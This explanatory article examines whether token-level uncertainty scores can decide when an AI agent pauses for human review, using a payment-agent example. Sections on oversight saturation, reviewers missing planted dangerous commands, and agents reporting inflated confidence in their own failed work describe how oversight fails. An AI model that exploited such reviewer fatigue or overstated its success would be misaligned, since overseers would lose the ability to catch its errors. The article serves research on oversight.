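# Token-level uncertainty as a trigger for human review of AI agents

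## What an uncertainty trigger is meant to do

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by using tools, such as a mailbox search or a payment system, and reading what they return. An uncertainty trigger is a rule that pauses the agent when its own output looks unreliable, so that a person can review the work or make the decision. This pause is called an escalation. Some signals for the rule require extra computation because a developer has to prompt the model to rate its confidence, or run it several times and compare the answers. Token-level uncertainty requires almost none, because the model already computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before writing one. A token-level uncertainty score is any score that summarises these probabilities over a step. It is an open question whether such scores are good enough to determine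 when a person should look.

For example, an agent in a small company's accounts office might be told to pay the September invoice from a paper supplier. The agent searches the mailbox and finds an invoice for €4,800. It looks up the supplier in the company's register and compares the bank details. Then it submits the payment. Each of these is a step, one cycle in which the agent reasons, acts and receives a result. The whole sequence is a run, which many papers call a trajectory. The mailbox may hold two similar invoices, the register may list two suppliers with nearly the same name, or the account number on the invoice may differ from the one on file. Only the last step moves money, but a mistake in either earlier step can send it to the wrong account.

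*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods designed for single answers do not carry over to agents. A chatbot that fails produces wrong text, but an agent that fails may have made a booking, changed a database or issued an irreversible command. Uncertainty can also fall during a run, because the agent can look something up or ask the user before it acts.

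### Asking always, never, or when unsure

An agent can ask before every action or never ask, and neither policy needs an uncertainty score. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has offered both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a default of asking for approval before running commands or modifying files, and a setting that turns off all such prompts, which the company calls unsafe in most situations. Under the default, users who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. In the accounts office, asking at every step would produce 600 requests a day for 200 invoices, while never asking would let a payment to the wrong supplier go out unseen.

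Asking only when unsure seems like an obvious compromise. The agent pays the routine invoices alone and stops at the one with two possible suppliers. This is appealing because human attention is scarce. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats that scarcity as central to oversight: once agents run continuously, a supervisor has to choose which of them to look at, and needs criteria for when an agent should stop and ask. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that it can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares two guards for a coding agent, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second guard may be less safe than most people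 would think, because a reviewer who has approved three hundred harmless actions will probably approve the next one too, whatever it is.

An agent's uncertainty alone does not determine whether it should ask for help. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers and robots, describes a choice between acting, gathering more information and asking for help. It points out that doubt that is tolerable before a reversible action may be unacceptable before an irreversible one. If the accounts agent is unsure which of two files holds the invoice, it can open both, but if it is equally unsure which of two accounts to pay, it has reason to stop.

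The company could also let the agent decide when to ask for review, but *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how readily they escalate, and that neither size nor family predicts the difference. The implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, for example, are 38 percentage points apart. With an explicit trigger, the company can at least see and change the threshold.

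*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of declining when unsure to Chow's reject option of 1970, which lets a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty instead of guessing. In language models, uncertainty was at first used mainly to grade finished answers. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how it came to steer the model while it works. By 2023, low confidence could trigger a document search in the middle of an answer, and a robot planner called KnowNo asked for help when too many plans remained plausible. Later systems used uncertainty to decide when to call a tool. Some of the agent methods listed in *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) use it to decide when to reset the communication between agents, make an agent reflect on its progress, or hand a step to a stronger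 model. Many of these triggers call on more computation, not on a person, which limits what their success can show about human review, because a stronger model, unlike a person, does not tire of requests.

### From token probabilities to a human response

Six links connect the model's probabilities to a stopped payment: token probabilities, step score, prediction of failure, threshold, request and human response. Oh and colleagues note that most frontier models do not consistently provide token probabilities, so the company may have to run an open model itself. A formula then turns the probabilities of one step into a step score. Submitting the payment might take 200 tokens. Most of them are fixed formatting that the model writes with near certainty, and only a handful name the supplier, the amount and the account.

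An uncertainty trigger is meant to predict failure, so a high score should go with a wrong step or a failed run. This prediction can fail even when the probabilities describe the text well. If a fraudster sends a forged invoice, the agent copies the forged account number with very high probability because the digits are on the page, and the step score stays low. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that part of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and surroundings, and that inspecting the model cannot measure that part.

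The agent pauses when the score is above the threshold and continues when it is below. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), major agent platforms have converged on a common design in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person and resumes only after the person's decision is recorded. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a plain confirmation and a "return of control", in which the person can change the parameters or add context before the action runs. In the accounts office, a request that reads only "Approve payment of €4,800?" would give the clerk little information for judging the payment, while one that shows the two account numbers side by side would expose the problem. The clerk may then correct the payment, reject it, approve it after checking, or approve it without reading the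 request.

### How to measure a score

Four terms describe how a trigger performs. To illustrate them, suppose the agent prepares 100 payments, 10 of which are wrong, and the trigger pauses it 20 times.

| | Agent pauses | Agent continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct payments | 12 | 78 | 90 |

The base rate of errors is 10 in 100, or 10%. Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of wrong payments that the trigger catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision (positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of review requests that involve wrong payments, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The other 12 requests, which paused correct payments, are false alarms.

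Precision depends heavily on the base rate of errors, so it falls as the agent improves, even if the trigger works exactly as well as before. If only 10 payments in 1,000 are wrong, and the trigger still catches 80% of the wrong payments and stops 12 in every 90 correct ones, it catches 8 errors and raises 132 false alarms. Precision drops from 40% to just under 6%.

A trigger's recall is only meaningful alongside its false-alarm rate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how well entropy, the spread of a model's reported beliefs, flagged wrong placements when models placed pieces in a joint task with a partner. A rule that hedged whenever the entropy exceeded its median would have caught 57–68% of the wrong placements. It would also have flagged 41–48% of the correct ones, and its precision was barely above the base rate of errors. A coin toss would flag half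 of each, so the rule was only modestly better than chance.

AUROC describes a score before anyone has chosen a threshold. It is the chance that a random failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a random success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong payments have scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and three correct ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one wrong and one correct payment. The wrong payment has the higher score in five of them, all except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

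Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the payments it gives an 80% chance of being right are right. Ranking well means scoring correct payments above wrong ones, and a score can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose two of ten payments are wrong. A model that gives the eight correct payments 99% and the two wrong ones 97% ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, and a threshold at 98% would catch both errors. But it is very poorly calibrated, because none of the payments at 97% is right. A model that gives all ten payments 80% is perfectly calibrated, since eight of them are right, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its scores don't help a reviewer choose which two to check. Lin and colleagues make the same point about any constant prediction that equals the average success rate.

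When a trigger's threshold is set from past cases, its performance depends mainly on how well its scores rank cases, so correcting their calibration may not improve the choice of cases to review. Calibration matters when the company wants to set the threshold from costs, for example by asking for review whenever the chance of a wrong payment exceeds 2%. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They corrected the agents' confidence scores with a standard formula that rescales scores without changing their order. The average gap between stated and observed success fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions about when to intervene were no better, even with newly chosen thresholds.

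### What has to hold for the idea to work

An uncertainty trigger works only if the score singles out steps where a person would help and the person is still paying attention when the request arrives.

To identify the steps where a person would help, a trigger has to do more than predict failure. Two runs in the accounts office might each have an 80% chance of failing. In one, the agent cannot tell two suppliers apart, and a clerk who knows both can settle the matter in seconds. In the other, the supplier never sent the invoice, so no answer from the clerk will let the run succeed. Asking is useful only in the first run, even though both have the same failure score. Zhang, Wan and colleagues found this pattern in ALFWorld by replaying runs to the same point and trying each option from there. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, the best choice was handing over to an expert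 in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%. The two groups were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. Li and colleagues, who tried four kinds of automatic help at every step except the last in 1,864 runs, reached a similar result for token-based scores. Combined, the scores detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no single score reliably located the step where help was useful.

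Interruptions can also do damage. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict the failure of agents, and it did so with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. Vasudev and colleagues explain the loss by counting two kinds of change: recoveries, where a task that would have failed now succeeds, and disruptions, where a task that would have succeeded now fails. If *p* is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that recover and *d* the share of the successes that the intervention disrupts, then

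change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

The intervention helps only if the agent's failure rate *p* exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the recovery rate and *d* is the disruption rate. In a pilot on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was roughly 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so intervening helped a little. With the same recovery and disruption rates, intervening on an agent that mostly succeeds would clearly lower its success rate.

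Human review may well disrupt less than these automatic corrections did. A clerk who reads a correct payment and approves it doesn't change the agent's run. But the review takes up the clerk's attention, which affects the second condition. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this demand on attention to what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when the system needs help. Someone overseeing an agent has to judge each request with an expert's knowledge of the task, while keeping track of a plan that the agent has advanced several steps since the previous request.

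In the table above, the trigger sent 8 of the 10 wrong payments to the clerk. If the clerk notices the error in half of those, the company stops 4 of the 10, so the whole system has a recall of 40%, compared with 80% for the trigger alone. If the clerk did as well as the testers in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, who caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, the company would stop about one. Those testers were approving a coding agent's commands, and a clerk who checks payments for a living may do much better.

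The two conditions also conflict. A lower threshold catches more wrong payments but sends more requests, which can make the reviewer less attentive to all of them. Turan simulated this with 125 coding-agent actions and a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the guard escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of all actions. Turan assumed the decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people, so the accounts office cannot use the simulation to determine how many requests a day its clerk can handle.

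## How a step's uncertainty is computed from token probabilities

Before it writes a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, the logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1, so that a token *k* with logit *z*ₖ gets the probability

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The model picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. A step of *n* tokens therefore has *n* probabilities, one for each token the model wrote, and a full distribution over the alternatives at each position. A trigger needs a single number, which can be computed from these values in several ways.

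### From token scores to a step score

Most formulas start from the negative log-probability of a token, −ln *p*. It is 0 for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. The sum of these values over a step is the negative log of the product of the token probabilities. That product is the sequence probability, the chance that the model would write exactly this text if it drew each token at random from its distribution.

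Entropy uses the probabilities of the alternative tokens as well as that of the chosen token. At one position it is *H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the probability of token *k*. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each.

Suppose the accounts agent writes a short payment command of 20 tokens. Eighteen of them have a probability of 0.99. Another is a word in the payment note, where "invoice" and "bill" each have a probability of 0.5. The last is a digit of the account number, which has a probability of 0.6. To keep the entropies simple, suppose also that only two tokens have a nonzero probability at each position.

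| Score | Formula | Payment command |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ | 0.25 |
| Summed negative log-probability | −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) | 1.38 |
| Mean negative log-probability | the sum divided by *n* | 0.069 |
| Perplexity | exp(mean negative log-probability) | 1.07 |
| Maximum negative log-probability | largest −ln *p*ᵢ | 0.69 (the word in the note) |
| Mean token entropy | (*H*₁ + … + *H*ₙ) / *n* | 0.12 |
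| Maximum token entropy | largest *H*ᵢ | 0.69 (the word in the note) |

Some of these rows are the same score on a different scale. Perplexity rises with the mean negative log-probability, so the two rank steps identically. The sum and the sequence probability also give the same ranking, but in reverse order. The scale still matters when copying a threshold from a paper. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) uses the name perplexity for the mean without the exponential, which would be 0.069 here. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) combines a base-2 logarithm with a base-*e* exponential, which would give 1.11.

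### Routine tokens, length and wording

A perplexity of 1.07 is close to the minimum of 1, even though the account number was far from certain. If the digit's probability had also been 0.99, the perplexity would have been 1.05. The difference is small because perplexity averages over all the tokens, including the 18 routine ones. In a 200-token command with the same two uncertain tokens, perplexity drops to 1.02.

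Sequence probability has the opposite weakness, because every additional token lowers it. A 200-token command in which every token has a probability of 0.99 has a sequence probability of 0.13, lower than the 0.25 of the short command with the doubtful digit. If the company sent commands below 0.2 for review, the clerk would see the routine payment but not the doubtful one.

The maximum depends much less on length, but in the example it falls on the choice between "invoice" and "bill" in the note, which makes no difference to the supplier. A wrong digit would send €4,800 to a stranger. The probabilities alone can't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about meaning.

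Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, show the same mixture in a real tool call. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrongly added the argument `year=1882`. Nearly all the tokens had probabilities close to 1. Fewer than five had lower probabilities; one of these was in that argument, but another was a choice between single and double quotation marks.

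Their remedy is to score only the tokens that determine whether to call a tool, which tool to call, and which arguments and values to use. Averaged over eight open models, this raised the AUROC of the summed score from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not statistically significant. Calibration improved more, with the average error falling from 0.147 to 0.091. The rule works from the syntax of the call, so it would drop the quotation mark but keep the word in the payment note, because the note is also an argument. The company would have to specify which fields matter. If it scored only the account number, with one token at 0.6 and, say, seven at 0.99, the sequence probability would be 0.56 and the maximum uncertainty would be at the 0.6 digit.

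No formula is clearly best. On a mixture of tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to answer requests with correct tool calls, Ye and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.76 for the sum, 0.72 for the maximum and 0.71 for the mean. The number of tokens alone reached 0.61, probably because requests that need several calls are both longer and harder. Length may therefore account for some of the sum's advantage. In the household simulation ALFWorld, Piatrashyn and colleagues found that mean entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.71, than sequence probability at 0.70 and perplexity at 0.68. Yet perplexity gave the best success rates when they used the scores to hand difficult steps to a larger model.

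Some methods fall between the mean and the maximum. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) averages only the highest 0.1% of token entropies in long reasoning texts. With Qwen3 4B, this average had a correlation of −0.55 with the share of correct answers. *Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025) makes a model revise its answer if perplexity exceeds 1.4, if any token's entropy exceeds 1.5, or if at least three tokens have probabilities below 0.5. The payment command would meet none of these conditions. But if the remaining 0.4 of probability at the doubtful digit were spread evenly over the nine other digits, the entropy there would rise from 0.67 to 1.55 and trigger a revision, even though the chosen digit still had a probability of 0.6.

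### Data ambiguity and lack of knowledge

A low probability can mean that the model has learned several good continuations, or that it has learned none. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two contrasting examples from Llama 2. When asked to name an American president, the model gave its most likely name a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned so many. When asked about the future of the universe, an unsolved problem, it was far more confident because it had learned only one hypothesis.

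They argue that softmax discards the information that would separate the two cases. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues treat the height of the logits as the amount of evidence the model gathered in training. They take the *K* largest logits as the parameters *α*₁, …, *α*ₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Large parameters concentrate it around one set, while small ones leave many sets plausible. With *α*₀ as the sum of the parameters and ψ as the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function), the two measures are

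data ambiguity = −Σₖ (*α*ₖ/*α*₀) × [ψ(*α*ₖ + 1) − ψ(*α*₀ + 1)]

lack of knowledge = *K* / Σₖ (*α*ₖ + 1).

The literature calls ambiguity aleatoric uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. For logits of 20 and 18, lack of knowledge is 2/40, or 0.05, and for 30 and 28 it is 2/60, or 0.033. A comma that the model could replace with many other words should score high on ambiguity and low on lack of knowledge, so it need not count as a warning. In the payment command, separating the two would ideally remove the warning on the word in the note and keep the one on the digit.

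The training loss does not support the method's assumption that higher logits mean more knowledge. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss as a sum that includes a penalty on the size of the logits, but the other terms cancel that penalty exactly. The ambiguity measure also does not match the model's behaviour. For two tokens with logits of 20 and 18, it is 0.68, almost the maximum of 0.69, although the model would choose the first token 88% of the time.

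The case for the method is therefore empirical. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the product of the two measures had an AUROC of 0.70–0.80 across six Llama models, compared with 0.64–0.73 for entropy. This test used answers to single questions rather than an agent's steps, though Karli and colleagues include both measures in a trigger for robots that ask for help.

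Some researchers doubt that the split makes sense for language models. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026) cites work that finds the usual definitions contradictory in open-ended conversation, and instead attributes uncertainty to ambiguous input, missing knowledge or random sampling. It measures missing knowledge by comparing five separately fine-tuned copies of a model. On trivia questions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, perhaps because copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge.

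### Which tokens to score

An agent's step can contain reasoning, a tool's name and the arguments for it. The model reads the tool's result rather than generating it, so the result doesn't contribute directly to the step's uncertainty score.

Scoring only the tool call can miss uncertainty that appears earlier, in the reasoning. If the agent is uncertain between two accounts while reasoning and then settles on one, it copies that account number into the call with near certainty, so the call gets a low uncertainty score. Scoring the reasoning tokens would capture the earlier uncertainty, but it would also pick up many harmless choices of wording. Piatrashyn and colleagues compared the two on 2,411 steps from 100 ALFWorld runs, with another model, GPT-5.2, judging which steps were wrong. Both kinds of tokens helped identify wrong steps, but action tokens did better. Mean entropy had an AUROC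 of 0.71 on the action tokens and 0.60 on the reasoning tokens, while sequence probability had 0.70 and 0.68.

Scoring only the tool's name doesn't necessarily help. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) tested several such scores on four models. On one, Gemma 3 4B, the log-probability of the name predicted wrong calls no better than chance. The difference in score between the full names of the top two candidates did about as well as a measure based on the model's internal activations, which had AUROCs of 0.61–0.78. However, computing that difference requires scoring every candidate name. In the accounts office, most costly mistakes would probably be in the arguments, since the agent is unlikely to confuse paying an invoice with searching a mailbox.

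### What sampling settings change

The same model can produce different scores for the same command if its settings change. The software divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. With only two candidates, a digit with a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 has 0.69 at temperature 0.5 and 0.55 at temperature 2. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, such as 0.9, then discards the others and rescales the ones it kept. In the payment command, that would turn every 0.99 into 1 and raise the sequence probability from 0.25 to 0.30. A threshold set under one configuration doesn't carry over to another, so the company should compute its score at a fixed temperature and before any tokens are discarded.

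Computing entropy over only the most likely tokens has a smaller effect. Scalena and colleagues use the top 20, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, because these tokens usually hold nearly all the probability and a full vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries.

A step's maximum negative log-probability also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Random sampling would pick the less likely digit 40% of the time, and that digit's negative log-probability of 0.92 would then be the step's maximum. The entropy at that position would be the same whichever digit the model picked.

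### Asking the model or comparing several samples

Other methods estimate uncertainty for the answer as a whole. For P(True), the developer shows the model its own output, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True". This requires access to token probabilities and one more call, which has to process the task again but generates only one token. For stated confidence, the developer asks the model to write a number such as "90%". This adds only a few words and works through any interface, because it doesn't require token probabilities. However, the number is itself generated text and may not match the probabilities of the tokens in the payment command.

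Semantic entropy measures agreement among several samples. The developer has the model write the same step, say, ten times, groups the versions by meaning and calculates

semantic entropy = −Σ꜀ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the share of group *c*, either by number of samples or by their sequence probabilities. Suppose six of ten payment commands name one account and four name another. Grouped by supplier, amount and account, they have an entropy of 0.67. Grouped by exact text, they might split again over "invoice" and "bill" into groups of three, three, two and two, and the entropy would double to 1.37 because of a harmless word. This is how semantic entropy can separate wording from meaning, provided that the grouping is right. Ye and colleagues found that the usual grouping method, a language model that judges whether two texts imply each other, worked badly on tool calls. Comparing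 the parsed structure of the calls worked better.

Even so, the additional samples helped little in their tests. Semantic entropy with ten samples had an AUROC of 0.74 at best on the combined tasks, against 0.76 for the summed score from a single answer and 0.68 for P(True). Tool calls leave the model little freedom. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 for questions in ordinary language, so the samples were often the same, even when they were wrong. With 30 samples, semantic entropy matched the summed score on requests that the available tools could fulfil, but it took 30 times as much computation. The eight models had at most 12 billion parameters, and each request was a single exchange, so results could differ for a large model in a long run.

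Agreement among samples is also misleading when the model is consistently wrong. Taparia and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first film, and it kept answering *The Gangster* instead of *The Kentuckian*. Greedy decoding makes this worse because it hides alternatives that random sampling would reveal. For Llama 3 8B, disagreement among five samples predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on trivia but only 0.53 on school mathematics, where a model can repeat the same faulty reasoning each time. An agent can draft a payment ten times and compare the drafts before submitting one, but it cannot submit the payment repeatedly to see whether the results agree.

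### Which interfaces return token probabilities

A company that runs an open model itself can read all of these numbers, including the logits. If a provider hosts the model, the company can still get most of them. Piatrashyn and colleagues obtained token probabilities for Qwen and Llama models through Together AI, a commercial provider. They also used GPT-5.2 to take over difficult steps and to judge which steps were wrong, but neither role required its token probabilities.

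OpenAI's own interface is more restrictive. As of September 2026, the API reference *Create a model response* lists log-probabilities for the text of the model's messages. Its entry for a tool call has fields for the name and arguments but none for log-probabilities, and reasoning tokens are available only in encrypted form. The company could therefore score a message in which the accounts agent explains a payment, but not the payment command itself.

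A developer might get around this by having the model write the command as ordinary text, which separate software then turns into a payment. This workaround also has limits. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported receiving log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that a request worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4-mini without a useful error message.

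Switching reasoning off is not always possible. OpenAI allows it for GPT-5.6, but its page *GPT-6 Astra* gives "low" as the minimum setting for that later, more capable model. EvoLink, which resells access to AI models, lists log-probabilities among the options that GPT-6 Astra rejects. The accounts office may therefore have to use a weaker agent to get token scores.

An open model can also serve as a proxy for the closed one. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a proxy to reproduce a closed model's answers, runs each request and answer through it, and applies the Dirichlet measures to the proxy's logits. The result depends on how closely the proxy imitates the original, and the proxy's uncertainty may be high for an account number where the original model's was low.

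## Whether the score matches the chance of error

If the accounts office wants the clerk to see every payment with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, its scores have to be calibrated. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee this, so the office has to measure calibration separately.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. A developer collects past outputs with known outcomes and sorts them into bins of similar confidence. In each bin, the developer compares the average confidence with the share of outputs that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

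ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in bin *m* and *n* is the total. Here is an example with 100 payments:

| Confidence | Payments | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Below 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.049. On average, the confidence is off by about five percentage points.

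The ECE depends on the bins. With all 100 payments in one bin, the average confidence is 0.909 and the share right is 0.88, so the ECE drops to 0.029 because the underconfidence at the bottom cancels part of the overconfidence at the top. Very small bins raise the ECE. If ten payments each have exactly a 90% chance of being right, the share that is right will often be 80% or 100%, and the expected gap is about 0.07 even though the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method looks best. They recommend also reporting the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It needs no bins, and it improves when a score separates right outputs from wrong ones.

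ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Taparia and colleagues grouped trivia questions by how much a model's answers varied across rephrasings and repeated samples. The ECE was 0.635 where the answers varied least and 0.125 where they varied most. Most of the gap in the low-variation group must be underconfidence, because the model was right on 83% of those questions and so could be overconfident by at most 17 points on average. A company that mistook the gap for overconfidence would send the model's safest answers for review.

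### What training does to calibration

According to Lin and colleagues, a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues found that sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts. These models had only been trained to predict the next token. Developers then turn such a model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which uses example conversations, and by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 as finding that this later training hurts calibration even when it improves accuracy.

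*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) describes the damage as a "collapse" of the output distribution, in which the model puts too much of its probability on too few answers. It also found that the answers of the chat version of Llama 2 depended more on how a question was phrased than those of the pretrained version. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouping their answers by meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with less than a billion parameters. Later training or letting the model reason before it answered could disrupt this calibration. In mathematics, reasoning made pretrained models underconfident.

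One likely cause is the way developers grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. The format of a conversation may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work showing that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. That could inflate scores from P(True), the method in which a model judges its own output.

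Many developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the model earns a reward only if its final answer is right. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, measured what this does to token probabilities. They used three small Qwen3 models on two commonsense tests and two content-moderation tasks, and took the probability of the token that gives the decision, such as "B", as the confidence. They compared this kind of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct decision, without any reasoning. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test:

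| Further training | Accuracy, 1.7B model | ECE, 1.7B model | Accuracy, 8B model | ECE, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| Supervised | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the ECE a little, mainly because more answers were right. Confidence stayed close to 1. Unlike the pretrained models in the earlier studies, these models were already overconfident before the additional training, but they also reasoned before answering.

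Yaldiz and colleagues then sampled 64 answers per question from the original models. Depending on the model and task, 94.6–99.9% of the answers had a decision token with a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong. To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite decision. The model changed its decision in 92–100% of cases, and the new decision again had a probability close to 1. The decision token's probability therefore shows how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, but is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Similarly, if the accounts agent copied an account number from its reasoning, the copied number would have a high probability even if the agent had been unsure of it earlier.

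*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion about GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Yaldiz and colleagues used. It reports that such algorithms make calibration worse because their learning objective isn't aligned with calibration. The two results may be compatible, since models that already put nearly all their probability on one answer have little room to become more confident. Both studies tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on single questions, so neither shows how well the token probabilities of a large agent are calibrated.

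### How agents rate their own work

Most of the available measurements for larger agents are of stated confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. After each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model read the proposed change and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewing agent could search the code but not run the tests.

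| Model | Average predicted success | Achieved success | AUROC of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The predictions were far too high, and they barely separated good changes from bad ones. Newer models have replaced all three, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

Reviewing agents that saw only the task and the existing code did slightly better than those that saw the result, with AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewing agent from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the estimated chance of success before the attempt was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After the attempt, the estimate rose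 to 82%, but the change had failed.

Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before the attempts, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these joint predictions were right.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimated chances of success fell about equally for successes and failures, so the instruction lowered the estimates without helping to distinguish the two. For Claude, they fell more for failures, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks this could be due to chance.

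An agent's tools also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that evidence-retrieval tools systematically make agents overconfident because the results are noisy. It also found that verification tools give definite feedback that keeps the reasoning grounded. In the accounts office, a mailbox search will usually return something that looks like the right invoice, while a tool that compares two account numbers and reports a mismatch is harder to misinterpret.

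### From calibrated steps to a calibrated run

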